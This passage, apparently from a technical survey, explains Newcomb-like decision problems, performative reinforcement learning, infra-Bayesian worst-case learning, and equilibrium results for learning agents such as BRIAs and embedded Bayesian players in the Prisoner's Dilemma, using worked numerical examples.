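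The case against requiring ratifiability is that ratifiable policies can earn less than other policies. Always taking one box earns 10, while the ratifiable policy earns 5, and in the examples above the ratifiable policies worth −24 and −3 are far worse than the best available. Taking both boxes yields 15 only when the predictor expects one box, so an agent that reliably takes both never gets the 15. An agent that can choose its policy before the predictor examines it therefore has no reason to insist on ratifiability. The argument for ratifiability is stronger when the agent cannot influence the prediction.

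The conflict may be smaller for a causal agent that thinks it might be in the predictor's simulation, since Cooper and colleagues showed that such an agent can prefer to take one box. But a reward learner could not learn this from experience, because it records rewards only when it is outside the simulation.

### Learners that optimise the policy directly

Later work mostly studies these problems under the name "performative reinforcement learning", which Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) introduced in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces. In a problem with one state, this is the same as being strongly ratifiable. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most once the environment has responded. They prove that a learner converges to an approximately stable policy if it repeatedly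 finds the best policy for the current environment and then lets the environment respond. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly and that the learner's objective includes a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions.

In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) drops the smoothness assumption and lets the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture produces. Mandal constructs a problem in which no mixture comes close to global stability. Local stability is always achievable, but it weights each possible improvement by how often the current policies reach the relevant state. A mixture can therefore be locally stable even when a better plan leads through states those policies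 seldom visit. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes beats a mixture by 5 times the mixture's average probability of taking one box, so taking both is still the only stable choice even with mixing.

Bell and colleagues left open what happens to policy-gradient learners, which adjust the policy's probabilities in whatever direction seems to raise the expected reward. In Newcomb's problem, a policy that takes one box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so increasing p raises the reward at a rate of 5. But the standard formula treats the environment as fixed and compares only the rewards of the two actions, which gives 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5. The learner therefore moves towards taking both boxes. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that agents using ordinary policy gradients approach a stable equilibrium.

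*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing terms, which measure how the rewards and transitions change with the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the reward for both actions rises by 10 for each unit of p, and adding this 10 to −5 gives the correct slope of 5. The method requires a model of how the environment responds. In experiments, the learner earned more reward than learners that aim for stability. The theorem guarantees only that it comes within about 1/(1 − γ) of the best value, where γ is the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that gap is as large as the highest possible discounted total.

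A learner can also estimate the slope without such a model. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) have the learner deploy slightly different policies, let the environment respond to each, and compare their total rewards. It would earn 8 at p = 0.6 and 7 at p = 0.4, which again gives a slope of 5. Chen and Huang prove that their method gets as close as desired to the optimal policy in a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the precision. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly and that the objective include a bonus for randomising that is large relative to the environment's response.

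If the rewards in Newcomb's problem are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem requires that bonus to be so large that the "optimal" policy takes one box no more than about 52% of the time. A much smaller bonus would also work in this problem, because the slope always favours one box, but the theorem does not cover it.

As another approach, Bell and colleagues (2021) suggested learning a function that predicts the expected reward of any whole policy. In principle this avoids the failures of learning action values, but they did not know how practical it would be. An agent could also rank whole policies by their worst case, as in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

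## How can an agent plan when none of its models is true?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Its central rule is to rank policies by their worst case. The theory is part of Kosoy's research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and it is meant for agents too small to hold a complete and accurate model of their world. A Bayesian mixture needs a grain of truth to guarantee good predictions. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world, which can be true even if every complete model the agent can handle is false.

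For example, the delivery driver might assume only that the highway is clear with a probability of at least 0.65 every day. This could be true whatever the roadworks, the weather and the other drivers are like. This assumption corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the driver does not say which of them is more likely.

### Sets of probabilities

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty over a set of possibilities to which an agent assigns no probabilities. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, trace the mathematics to Isaac Levi, whose "credal set" is a set of distributions that includes its own limits and every average of its members. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) credits Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) with the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case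 expectation.

Manish Aryal, Agnivo Banerjee and colleagues give a simple example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. An agent can play one of two machines. The left machine gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the right machine does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities each round. The right machine guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and the left only 0.3, so the agent plays the right machine.

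A Bayesian agent needs a prior before it can choose. With a uniform prior, it also prefers the right machine, which then has a 0.6 chance of paying, against 0.5 for the left. But if it starts out certain that the chances are 0.7 for the left and 0.4 for the right, it prefers the left. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep playing the right machine even if it saw the left one pay more often, because the mechanism could change as soon as the agent switched.

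A predictor can exploit an agent that fills gaps in its model with a convenient assumption. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) imagines a predictor, Omega, with two questions whose answers are equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question does not depend on whether the Bayesian will answer correctly values the bet at 5 cents and accepts. But three times in four, the Bayesian would get at least one of the questions wrong, and Omega asks a question the Bayesian will get wrong whenever there is one. The bet is therefore worth 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

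An infra-Bayesian agent that allows for every way Omega might pick the question finds that the worst case is a loss, so it declines the bet. A Bayesian agent that suspected Omega would also decline, but it would need a specific theory of how Omega chooses. If the agent could answer by tossing a coin that Omega cannot foresee, the bet would be worth 5 cents whatever Omega did, and both agents should accept.

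### Affine measures and lower expectations

To handle a sequence of observations, the theory attaches two numbers to each distribution. An affine measure consists of a distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, where neither number is negative. If f is the total reward that each history brings, the affine measure gives it the value

a(f) = λ × E_μ[f] + b

At first, λ is 1 and b is 0, so this is an ordinary expected value. A hypothesis Ψ is a set of affine measures, and its lower expectation is the lowest value any of them gives. The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation.

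An agent can combine hypotheses by taking a weighted average over them, or by leaving them unweighted and judging each policy by its worst case. Suppose a bold policy is worth 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, while a cautious policy is worth 0.4 under both. With equal weights, the bold policy is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses it. Without weights, the bold policy is worth 0 and the cautious policy is worth 0.4, so the agent chooses the cautious one. An agent can also nest the two methods by putting weights on several hypotheses, each of which is itself an unweighted set.

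### Keeping to the plan after an observation

Suppose a dispatcher sends the delivery driver north or south with equal probability. The driver has two models of the city, A and B, and gives them no weights. There is nothing to decide in the north, where the trip is worth 1 under A and 0 under B. In the south, the highway is worth 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B, and the back road is worth 0.5 under both. Before the driver knows the destination, the possible plans compare as follows:

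| Plan for the south | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Back road | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The highway is the better plan because it does well under B, the model in which a trip north would be worthless.

Now the dispatcher sends the driver south. If the driver simply conditions each model on this news, the worst case is 0.2 for the highway and 0.5 for the back road. The driver would abandon the plan and take the back road, although nothing unexpected has happened.

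The infra-Bayesian update prevents this. It keeps only the part of each distribution that fits the observation, without scaling that part back up, and adds the value of the excluded branches to the offset:

new b = old b + λ × (expected reward from the branches that the observation rules out)

Model A now has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while Model B has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0. The highway is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.60 under A and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 under B, as in the table, so the driver still takes it. A last step rescales the values so that a reward of 0 in every remaining history is worth 0 and a reward of 1 in every remaining history is worth 1. Here it doubles every value, so the worst cases become 0.8 and 0.5 and their order doesn't change.

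The scale also records how well each model predicted the observation. If B had given a trip south a probability of only 0.01, its scale would now be 0.01, and the choice of road would hardly affect B's value.

With a single model, the offset adds the same amount to both roads, so the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. With several unweighted models, the driver has to remember what a trip north would have been worth, so its beliefs after the observation depend on its utilities, unlike a Bayesian's. Someone who thinks paying Omega after tails is foolish will also object to choosing a southern road for the sake of a northern trip that did not happen. The usual reply about committing in advance also applies.

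### Hypotheses that depend on the policy

In a Newcomb-like problem, the chance of each history depends on the agent's policy π. The theory therefore gives each policy its own set, Ψ(π), and compares the lower expectations across policies. In counterfactual mugging, after tails, the policy of paying has an offset of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 and a cost of 0.5 × $100 = $50, for a total of $4,950. The policy of refusing has an offset and a total of zero. The agent therefore pays, even though it has updated on the coin landing tails.

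A modeller can also represent a perfect predictor using only environments that respond to actions. Each environment has a fixed prediction written into it, and the modeller assigns an enormous reward, say 100, to any history in which the agent proves the prediction wrong. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 only if the predictor expects the agent to take one box, and the transparent box contains 1. An agent that takes only the opaque box gets 10 if the prediction was right and 100 if it was wrong. An agent that takes both gets 1 or 100. The worst case is therefore 10 for one box and 1 for both, so an agent that maximizes its worst-case reward takes one box. Without the artificial reward, the worst cases would be 0 for one box and 1 for both, and the agent would take both.

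Critics object that the modeller has simply built in the answer. The device also fails if the agent never gets a chance to prove the prediction wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the large box is empty, and the agent cannot show that it would have taken only the large box had it been full. Its worst-case payoff is then 1, the same as for an agent that always takes both, so the theory gives it no reason to prefer leaving the small box. Giving each policy its own set avoids this problem, because the set can exclude wrong predictions directly.

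### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. It stores only the corner points of each set, since the other points never determine the worst case and updating creates no new corners. When given a single model, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

They also tried it on Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α expects one box with probability

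q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's average reward is 10q, plus 1 whenever it takes both boxes:

V(p) = 10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The expected payoff rises with p, the probability of taking one box, exactly when 20α is greater than 11, so taking one box is best when the accuracy α exceeds 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box has an expected payoff of 9, and taking both has an expected payoff of 2. The implemented agent chose the better policy both above and below the 0.55 threshold.

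This shows little about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The worst case also plays no part, because each policy leads to a single distribution. Any agent that compared the expected rewards of whole policies would therefore make the same choice.

The "trap bandit" is a better test. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the lever that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which lever is better, but not to whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability that the world is risky and is greedy, meaning that it always pulls the lever with the higher expected reward.

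| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows everything about the world. The figures are consistent with 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped lever. Each such pull loses 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.4 = 9.6 on average, so in the median run the infra-Bayesian agent pulled that lever once. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times, because only a catastrophe could convince it that the world was risky.

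In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does much worse. Its regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times, at 0.4 a pull. The agent learns which lever gives a reward more often and then avoids it, because in a risky world that lever would be the one with the trap.

The contrast in risky worlds also depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. If a greedy Bayesian knows which lever pays more often and assigns probability q to a risky world, pulling that lever is worth 0.4 − 10q more than pulling the other, which is negative when q is above 0.04. A Bayesian with a prior of 5% would therefore also avoid the trap once it had identified the levers, even though the true probability is 99%.

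### Learning a partial description

An agent that knew only one wide set would never improve on its worst case. The theory of learning therefore gives the agent a class of partial hypotheses, of which at least one is true. Kosoy studied this problem for repeated choices in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In each round, the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Over T rounds,

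regret = T × V* − expected total reward

where V* is the best worst-case value that any option has under the true hypothesis. The learner competes with someone who knows that hypothesis but cannot foresee the adversary's choices.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to a much larger family of problems, including ones where each option is a whole policy for an episode of several steps. They measure regret against the worst-case value because competing with the best action in hindsight can require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with their length. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that regret grows no faster than about √T, while the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Part of their method imitates a prediction market, much as a logical inductor does.

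Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and the bound applies to each of them. If the highway is clear at least 65% of the time, it is also clear at least 30% of the time. A driver who considers both hypotheses must eventually average about 0.65 or more, so they cannot settle for the back road, which is worth 0.6. A BRIA has a similar guarantee.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is too slow to use. Kosoy and Pathak give the first polynomial-time algorithm, which also has regret of about √T. It works when the reward is linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen option to the average outcome. They prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard. They also describe a simpler learner that shows how an agent guided by worst cases can still explore. It starts with too small a set of outcomes it considers possible, so the worst cases look better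 than they are. It tests the option with the best apparent worst case by playing it for a block of rounds, and enlarges the set if the average outcome falls outside it.

The same idea applies to pure prediction. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lets a learner give several answers at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right answer and nothing that the true hypothesis forbids. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors.

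### Is the worst case a sensible guide?

Many people first object that worst-case choice is far too cautious. Any of us could die of a stroke in the next minute, but we do not choose our plans on that basis. The theory's defenders reply that an agent can give such a possibility a weight. Suppose the driver gives 5% to the hypothesis that anything might happen, which has a worst case of 0 on either road. If the highway is otherwise worth 0.7 and the back road 0.6, their values become 0.665 and 0.57, and the driver chooses as before. Without that weight, both roads would be worth 0 and the driver would have no reason to prefer either. The reply works, but only by using ordinary probabilities for the possibilities that would otherwise leave the agent unable to choose. In the trap bandit, a weight on the risky world would have avoided the large loss in safe worlds, but the agent would then have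 depended on getting that weight right.

Worst-case choice can also lead an agent to take too much risk. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* points out that the rule guards against not knowing the distribution but still averages over outcomes within each distribution. Suppose that under every distribution in the set, a bet wins $20 with probability 0.99 and loses $1,000 with probability 0.01. The worst-case expectation is then $9.80, so the agent accepts the bet every time.

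A more serious objection is that the agent's decisions depend on the choice of set, much as a Bayesian's depend on the prior. The infra-Bayesian agent played the right-hand machine because its lower limit was 0.4 and the other's was 0.3. The agent would have switched if the left machine's limit had been set at 0.41, and the theory has no rule for choosing the limit. The agent also has no protection against possibilities outside the set, just as a Bayesian has none against hypotheses with a prior of zero.

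One reply is that a limit takes less knowledge than a complete distribution. An engineer may know that a bridge will hold at least ten tonnes without knowing how likely it is to fail at twenty. The regret bounds also hold for every true hypothesis in the class, whatever weight anyone would have given it. But the class must still contain a true hypothesis, which is a weaker form of the grain-of-truth condition. If that hypothesis rules out very little, the guarantee is of little use. For example, the hypothesis that the highway is clear with a probability between 0 and 1 is always true, but a driver who knows only this has no guarantee of ever getting through.

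## What happens when such agents meet each other?

Omega and similar predictors are invented, but ordinary games contain predictors too. To choose well, a player has to work out what the other player will do, so each player's environment contains another player trying to predict it. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a player may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 if the sides match and the second wins 1 if they differ, so the second player wants to do the opposite of whatever the first expects.

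Theorists have proved results about games for BRIAs, agents with reflective oracles and embedded Bayesian agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents can behave quite differently. With the earlier payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.8 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

### What two BRIAs can settle on

A BRIA is an agent that does not overestimate its rewards and rejects a hypothesis only after testing it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem" about two BRIAs that play the same game repeatedly. The theorem depends on how much each player can guarantee itself with a single fixed action, whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting.

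The theorem states that if a mixture of outcomes gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, then some pair of BRIAs plays the outcomes with long-run frequencies as close to that mixture as desired, whatever hypotheses the two agents consider. Conversely, the earlier result on guaranteed payoffs implies that no BRIA that considers at least the simplest hypotheses averages less than its guarantee in the long run.

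The proof constructs the pair. To get close to constant cooperation, the two agents could use a shared source of random numbers to pick one of five kinds of round:

| Share of rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Rewards | Who is testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.8, 0.8 | Nobody |
| 1% | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 1 | Player 1 |
| 1% | Defects | Defects | 0.2, 0.2 | Player 1 |
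| 1% | Defects | Cooperates | 1, 0 | Player 2 |
| 1% | Defects | Defects | 0.2, 0.2 | Player 2 |

Each agent estimates a reward of 0.5 in every round. Its average reward is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.01 × (0 + 0.2 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.782, so it does not overestimate. It rejects only hypotheses that promise more than 0.5, and it tests them only when the other player makes the tested action as unrewarding as possible. Each test yields at most 0.2, so it lowers the rejected hypothesis's record by more than 0.3. The hypotheses cannot avoid this by making high promises only in ordinary rounds, because they cannot predict the random numbers.

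Suppose a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1. Player 1 would get that reward if it tested the hypothesis in an ordinary round, but it never does. Player 1 does get 1 for defecting when player 2 tests cooperation, but the BRIA standard lets an agent decide which rounds count as tests, and player 1 does not count that one. The hypothesis would still fail if that round counted, because player 1 averages only about 0.47 over all the rounds in which it defects.

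In the folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they expect to be better off later if they do. In the BRIA theorem, by contrast, each agent considers only the current round, so the threat of later punishment does not affect its choice. It keeps cooperating because whenever it tested defection, the other player defected in the same round and the result was poor.

Two well-known ways of learning always lead to defection here. In fictitious play, a player assumes that the other will cooperate with probability q, the share of past rounds in which the other cooperated. Cooperating is then worth 0.8q and defecting is worth q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.8q + 0.2, so the player defects. A learner that minimises regret also defects, because two players who always cooperated would each have a regret of 0.2 a round.

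The folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. In the prisoner's dilemma, it allows both players to defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, for an average payoff of 0.206 each. It also allows both to cooperate 70% of the time and player 2 to exploit player 1 in the other 30%, for average payoffs of 0.56 and 0.86. In matching pennies, no fixed action guarantees any wins, so the theorem allows one player to win 90% of the time, even though the other could win half the time by using a coin toss its opponent couldn't predict.

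The cooperative pair also has to coordinate its tests, which two separately designed agents would have no obvious way to do. If player 2 could not tell when player 1 was about to test defection, it would usually cooperate during those tests. The tests would then yield a reward of 1, and player 1 would learn to defect.

### Players that learn each other's strategies

A Bayesian player has beliefs about the other player's strategy, updates them as it sees what the other does, and plays whatever is best given those beliefs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives the other's actual strategy a probability above zero. This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other.

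Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example in which the players' beliefs cover the strategies they end up choosing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the players consider only "grim trigger" strategies, which cooperate until some round t, or forever, and switch to permanent defection as soon as anyone defects. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect from then on, so it does best to defect too. Before that, each player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. The best reply is therefore always another grim trigger strategy, which is in the class the players considered. But the class is tiny, and a player who considered only these strategies could not represent an opponent that forgives.

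Later work suggested that large classes of strategies were unattainable. John Nachbar proved that, in many games, four reasonable conditions cannot all hold: the players learn to predict each other; simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping two actions, give another strategy in the class; each player has a nearly best reply in the class; and for every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomised one might take. The conflict arises in games like matching pennies, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one action is always better.

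*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives a large class that works. The class contains every strategy that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. It includes all computable strategies, a mixture of all its own members, and the best replies to that mixture. It avoids Nachbar's result by violating the last of the four conditions. In round t, one of its randomised strategies uses the oracle to find what the t-th program in a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each at some point takes an action that this strategy never would.

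A separate difficulty, raised by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is that a rational player of matching pennies randomises only if both actions have exactly the same value, and a tiny random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their payoffs are computable numbers and cannot change in this way. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

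With this class, Bayesian players in any known, computable repeated game almost surely end up playing much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, even though they don't assume that anyone else is playing an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues see no good reason to assume this, since a player whose opponent usually plays rock in rock-paper-scissors should play paper.

Ordinary Bayesian players who do not know the game can get stuck, because they may believe that exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which each player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. For any chosen margin, the probability that each player's policy is within that margin of the best reply approaches 1. The players do not need to know at the start that other players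 exist.

Neither theorem determines whether players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a grim-trigger opponent who would otherwise cooperate forever, a player with discount factor γ gets 0.8 / (1 − γ) by cooperating and 1 + 0.2γ / (1 − γ) by defecting now, so it cooperates if γ is above 0.25. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection are then both equilibria. If the players care only about the current round, only defection is an equilibrium. The theorem about unknown games also measures success only from the current history onwards, so a Thompson sampler that defects once while experimenting, and thereby triggers permanent defection by its opponent, is still playing a best reply if it defects from then on.

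### Embedded equilibria

These Bayesian players predict the other's move without treating their own move as evidence about it. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues hold beliefs over universes that contain both players, so choosing to cooperate can make it more likely that the other is cooperating too. This calls for new definitions of equilibrium:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what the other does if it takes each action. Those beliefs must correctly predict everything that actually happens.
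- In an embedded equilibrium, the players also agree on what would follow from actions that nobody takes. They work this out from a shared probability distribution over universes, which represents how the players are related, for instance as relatives or as two runs of one program.

Mutual cooperation in a single round can satisfy both definitions. Suppose both players believe that they will both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Each player then expects a payoff of 0.8 given that it cooperates and 0.2 given that it defects. These expectations stay the same as ε shrinks to zero, so the players cooperate and nothing contradicts their beliefs. No Nash equilibrium of the single round includes cooperation. Correlated equilibria, where the players follow private messages from a common source, also exclude it, because a player who ignores its message doesn't expect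 the other to do the same.

The main convergence theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game in which players see all past moves and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each player plans optimally given its beliefs, and that these beliefs contain a grain of truth and never rule out any action in advance. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the players then get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all start with the same beliefs about universes, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. If each player instead treats its own policy and the other's as independent, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result.

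### How two copies come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues consider two copies of an agent that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having exactly its own policy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being a separate random draw from the same prior.

Suppose that both have defected for k rounds, and let m be the share of the prior belonging to policies that would have done so. If the players are copies, only one policy had to fit the record. If they are not, two did. The probability that they are copies is therefore

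s = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

A copy will match whatever the agent does next, so against a copy the agent gets 0.8 by cooperating and 0.2 by defecting. Against anyone else, it gets 0.2 more by defecting. If the agent gives probability s to its opponent being a copy, the expected advantage of cooperating is 0.6s − 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.8s − 0.2, so it cooperates when s is above 1/4. With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use (3, 2, 1 and 0), s has to be above 1/2.

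For illustration, let α be 0.05. Suppose 4% of the prior belongs to policies that never stop defecting against a defector, and half of the rest drops out each round:

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of a copy | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 | −0.160 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.092 | −0.126 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.158 | −0.073 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.248 | −0.002 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.345 | +0.076 |

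Both agents cooperate in the fifth round. Only 3% of the prior fits the new record, so the probability that the other agent is a copy rises to 0.64, and they cooperate from then on. If α had been below about 0.013, that probability would never have reached 1/4 and they would have defected forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, and the prior alone determines which one occurs. Meulemans and colleagues favour a large α because a prior that gives more weight to simple universes also gives more weight to identical agents.

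These agents do not cooperate with every player. The agent in the example would cooperate only once with a player that always defects, in the fifth round, because it would then see that its opponent was not a copy of itself. If its opponent always cooperated, the agent would learn this in the first round and exploit it forever.

An agent that keeps its beliefs about itself and its environment separate can behave the same way if it instead gives weight α to the hypothesis that the environment copies its moves. It then cooperates because it believes its own cooperation causes the other agent's. This belief is false, but the record of play between two such agents never contradicts it. Meulemans and colleagues think a large α is harder to justify in this case.

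When the players also have to learn their rewards, subjective equilibrium rules out almost no policies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Each player only has to hold the dogmatic belief that any departure from its policy would be disastrous.

### Is an agent's own action evidence about the other's?

Much of the difference between the three sets of results comes from how each agent decides what defecting would bring:

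| Agent | What it expects from defecting | Play if only the current round matters |
|---|---|---|
| BRIA | What defecting paid in the rounds it counts as tests | Close to any outcome that gives both more than 0.2, depending on the pair |
| Bayesian player with a reflective oracle | The payoff against its forecast of the other's move, which is the same for both actions | Defection |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | The payoff against its forecast of the other's move, given that it defects | Cooperation or defection, depending on the prior |

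A causal decision theorist would object that neither player can affect the other's move, so defecting yields 0.2 more whatever the copy does. Choosing to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate, but doesn't cause it to. Meulemans and colleagues accept that the simultaneous moves are causally independent in every universe that their agents consider in these repeated games. The moves are linked only in the agents' beliefs.

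They reply that you can't work out what would happen if one player changed its move without making an assumption. Classical game theory assumes that the other player's policy would stay the same, which may be wrong if both run the same program. Two copies that never randomise and have seen the same things must make the same move, so neither can gain the extra 0.2 on which the causal argument relies. Copies that reason causally get 0.2 each, while copies that take their similarity into account can get 0.8 each.

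The causal theorist can answer that this compares pairs of agents, not the options open to one agent. This is the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem, and the convergence theorem cannot resolve it because it assumes evidential reasoning. The argument for cooperating is strongest for exact copies. For players who are only similar, suppose a player expects the other to make the same move as it does with probability r. Cooperating is worth 0.8r and defecting is worth 0.2r + (1 − r), so cooperating is better only if r is above 0.625. Once a player cooperates every time, it gets no evidence about whether the other would match a defection.

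### Agents that choose their policies early

Demski's policy selectors, which use a logical inductor's early prices to choose how they will respond to later ones, might cooperate for a related reason. Demski suggests that the inductor knows so little at that stage that its prices imply a correlation between the two players' choices of policy. An agent that waited until it could predict the other's move would no longer treat the choices as correlated.

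Demski guesses that such agents would settle near a strategy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it assigns to the other player cooperating. Matching the other player's probability would already reward cooperation, because a player who cooperates with probability p against an opponent who matches it gets an average payoff of 0.2 + 0.6p, which rises with p. But two players who only match each other could stay at any shared probability, including zero. If each instead adds 0.05 to the probability it expects of the other, a pair that starts at 0.3 reaches full cooperation in 14 steps.

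This is a conjecture, and Demski calls the outcome only "plausible". Two NicerBots are not in equilibrium, because each could gain by cooperating slightly less. Against a NicerBot that adds 0.05 to the other player's probability of cooperating, a player does best to cooperate with probability 0.95. The NicerBot then always cooperates, and the player averages 0.81 instead of the 0.80 it would get by always cooperating. Demski thinks play might hover near NicerBot anyway.

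More complicated strategies can depend on other features of the opponent's policy, or on the prices of mathematical claims unrelated to the game. Both players could use those prices as a shared signal, so Demski expects the results to look more like correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria. Demski also expects play to change dramatically if the two agents select their policies at different stages of their reasoning.
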